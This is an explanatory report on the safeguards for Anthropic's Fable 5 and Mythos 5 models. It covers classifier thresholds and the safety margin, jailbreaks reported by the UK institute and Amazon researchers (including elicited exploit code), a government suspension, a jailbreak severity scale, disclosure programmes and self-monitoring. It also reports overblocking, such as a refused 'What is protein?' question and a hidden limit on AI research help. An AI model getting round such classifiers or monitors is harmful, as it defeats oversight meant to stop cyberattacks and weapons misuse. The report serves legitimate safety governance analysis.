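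The UK institute's experts did get past the safeguards in a more limited way. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation for the model and reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, then extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. This fits Anthropic's statement if the jailbreak did not unblock a wide enough range of behaviour to count as universal.

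### Classifiers, a weaker substitute and stored conversations

Anthropic had trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and classifiers checked both the requests and the answers. When a classifier flagged either one, the system sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. That less capable model was already public and lacked the abilities that made the new one dangerous.

Anthropic also began keeping all conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those of business customers. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic wanted the data to catch new attacks, new jailbreaks and misuse spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data and to record every time a person looked at it. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had a real drawback for customers.

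#### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity requests are dual use, meaning they can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic published the four categories that its classifiers try to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
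| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful request has to look very different from its usual form to get through. It calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

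To see how a margin works, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, and harmful requests normally score at least 70. The developer could block every request that scores 70 or more. If it blocks from 40 instead, the scores between 40 and 70 form the margin. Now suppose someone finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 20 points.

| Request | Usual score | Score with the jailbreak | Blocking from 70 | Blocking from 40 |
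|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a well-known flaw | 50 | 30 | Allowed with or without the jailbreak | Jailbreak succeeds |
| Build a working attack | 85 | 65 | Jailbreak succeeds | Still blocked |

With the wider margin, the jailbreak gets an answer the developer meant to block, but people could easily get that answer elsewhere. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 50 points would unblock both requests. Real jailbreaks also affect some kinds of request more than others. Anthropic therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly stay inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones.

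#### What the margin cost users

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the model's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and cites the question "What is protein?" as an example of overblocking.

The blocks also distorted tests of what the model could do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the higher figure covers only the questions Fable 5 answered, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the full set. On a test of agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards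 diverted about 15% of the tasks.

Anthropic made its first correction the day after the launch. It had also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models, and had not planned to tell users when the limit applied. Anthropic estimated in the system card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the limit visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). From then on, these requests went openly to Opus 4.8. The change also made errors easier to find, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

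### The directive of 12 June

Claims that people had broken the safeguards soon became public. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic denied that anyone had shown it a serious bypass. It said the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced harmless answers or minor findings, with no capability gain specific to its most powerful models.

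Officials acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

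The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to CNAS. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in its client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, and advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

CNAS writes that the Commerce Department issued the directive after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic says that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

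### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. On this evidence, using the method on Fable 5 to get these results would have given an attacker no advantage over using a weaker model.

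The government's published reasons are much less detailed. CNAS quotes the administration as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Such a report is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do.

The best argument for the government is that the method might later have exposed more dangerous abilities than those in the report. Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in the report, and shows that those answers were nothing special. To find out whether the method was dangerous, a tester would also need to try it on flaws that only Fable 5's underlying model could find. Anthropic said the method had exposed no such abilities, but it did not describe a test of this kind. Officials who had read Anthropic's documentation would also have known that the UK institute had extended its own jailbreak from single exchanges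 to agents within days.

The exploit code is awkward for Anthropic too, because its categories place exploit writing under high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block. This answer therefore seems to have gone beyond the low-risk part of the margin. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak does allow for some ambiguous cases like this, and Haiku 4.5 easily produced the same code, which suggests the code could have done little harm.

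These uncertainties could justify a short pause while officials tested the method, particularly as a provider can restore a hosted model later, but they are a weaker reason to keep the model from the public for almost three weeks. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything. This argument is persuasive because testers keep finding such jailbreaks in every leading developer's models.

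### Responses short of withdrawal

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do when it discovers a danger after release: restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict some of its abilities, prohibit some uses or shut it down. CNAS recommends that governments match their response to the severity of the jailbreak, and lists options from a patch to a complete loss of public access. Several of these measures were possible for Fable 5.

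| Response | How well it would have suited this case |
|---|---|
| Ban the accounts that used the method | Poorly, because the known users were researchers and others could learn the method |
| Limit the number of requests | Partly, because this slows a search through a lot of software but one serious flaw can be enough |
| Send nearly all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 | Well, though many programmers would have lost Fable 5's help |
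| Restrict access to approved organisations | Well for defenders, but the public would still have lost access |
| Block the particular method | Well, once Anthropic had trained and tested a new classifier |

Sending nearly all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 was probably the best temporary measure. The system could already divert requests, and Anthropic was handling biology requests this way. Writers, accountants and most other users would have noticed little difference. Anthropic would have had to accept many more false alarms to block a method it considered harmless, but this would have disrupted its customers' work much less than losing the model.

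But none of these measures would have satisfied the directive once it arrived. Export controls restrict who may use a technology, while the danger here depended on what people could get the model to do. The directive would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 but not a French doctor. A government that can only regulate access by nationality will struggle to respond proportionately to a jailbreak.

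On 26 June, before the full return, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the negotiations had yielded "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

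### The new classifier

Anthropic trained an additional classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Even if only 1% of attempts get through, someone who tries a few hundred times will probably succeed at least once. But those attempts would set off the classifier hundreds of times, giving whoever monitors it a good chance of finding the account. The figure applies only to the reported method, and the classifier may or may not detect reworded versions like those that got past OpenAI's patches in 2023.

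Anthropic warned that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often, but gave no figure for the increase. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. The change may therefore have done more to reassure the government than to keep this information from attackers.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to notify it of significant jailbreaks. It also created a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. For the most severe jailbreaks, it committed to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed their severity.

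### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The recall had shown that companies and officials lacked a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores four properties, or axes:

- capability gain over the tools already available;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on;
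- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the method.

The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's worked examples. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, and a simple database attack found in ordinary tutorials gets CJS-0.

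Capability gain matters most, because if its score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that would have been the result in June. An official who disagreed would have had to show that the method could do something existing tools could not. Both sides would have known what to test, though the scale would not have settled the dispute.

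#### The same answer at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbreak had enabled a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when it became public and no other tool could detect it, the capability gain would have been large, because an attacker would have learned of a way into a great many systems. If a jailbroken model gives the same answer today, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

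This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond. But the safeguards failed equally in both cases, so a low score doesn't show that they are strong. A developer that wants to improve its classifiers also needs to record how often people get past them, regardless of how useful the answers are.

The starting point can move because scanners improve, but also because a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would then give an attacker less that is new, so the jailbreak's score would fall even though the public is no safer. Safeguards already differ in strength between models. In FAR.AI's July comparison, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each.

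#### Why judgement can only raise a score

Adding the scores can hide how jailbreaks differ. A jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on the other three axes gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. The first might let a single expert find a devastating flaw, while the second might give many amateurs slightly better help.

Anthropic therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum. Assessors can raise it, for example if a narrow or unreliable method has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. They can't lower it, which prevents a developer from explaining away an embarrassing result.

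However, the rule does not protect against low scores on the individual axes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers grade reports about their own products and have a reason to understate the severity. They support the scale but want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and tell every affected company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has seen these disagreements first-hand.

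While Fable 5 was still unavailable, CNAS published a rival set of four axes for assessing jailbreaks. Three broadly match Anthropic's measures of breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Anthropic's scale does not measure depth separately, though depth matters a great deal for hacking, which may take an agent hundreds of steps. CNAS also proposed that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run the assessment.

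By November the idea had spread beyond the Glasswing partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use. Ferreira compared the system to CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws. Five months after the recall, the Forum's system was still a proposal.

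### Reports from outside researchers

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, to collect cyber jailbreaks from the public. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish what they find once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other companies whose models have the same weakness.

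Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this much more open than the usual arrangement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks accept only approved participants and don't let them disclose their findings without permission. Several other companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

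The new programme covers only cybersecurity. It also pays nothing, so the temptation to sell a valuable jailbreak is stronger than with the paid bounties. Still, it gives researchers who want public credit a reason to tell Anthropic first, and Anthropic can learn about methods that its paid testers missed.

### Narrower blocks on biology

Anthropic relaxed its biology classifier on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a weaker model in its tests. People could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons.

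Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic had found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help with biological weapons, and such a user's requests can look like ordinary research. The company said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

This is staged release by function, one subject at a time. Starting with broad blocks made sense because wrongly blocking a question about protein is annoying, while missing a request for help with a weapon could be catastrophic. But missed requests are harder to discover than false alarms, because users complain only when a harmless question is blocked.

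### Monitoring after the return

Since June, Anthropic has also used Fable 5 to check the model's own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking the model whether the conversation might involve harm, what kind, and how urgently a person should review it. The model has already processed the conversation, so this assessment takes little extra computation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale misuse this way that its other methods had missed.

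*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) compared Fable 5's flags with those of a stronger classifier. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. As with Clio, the comparison can't reveal misuse that both systems missed. A jailbreak that convinces the model a request is legitimate might also affect its later assessment, which is a good reason to keep separate classifiers.

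Anthropic introduced an alternative to storing business customers' conversations itself with Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The system entered public beta in November. It checks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026). This should suit a bank or hospital with confidential data. It will be harder to rely on when the customer is misusing the model, as with the virus research platform, unless Anthropic can tell whether the customer has deleted or withheld any of the conversations.
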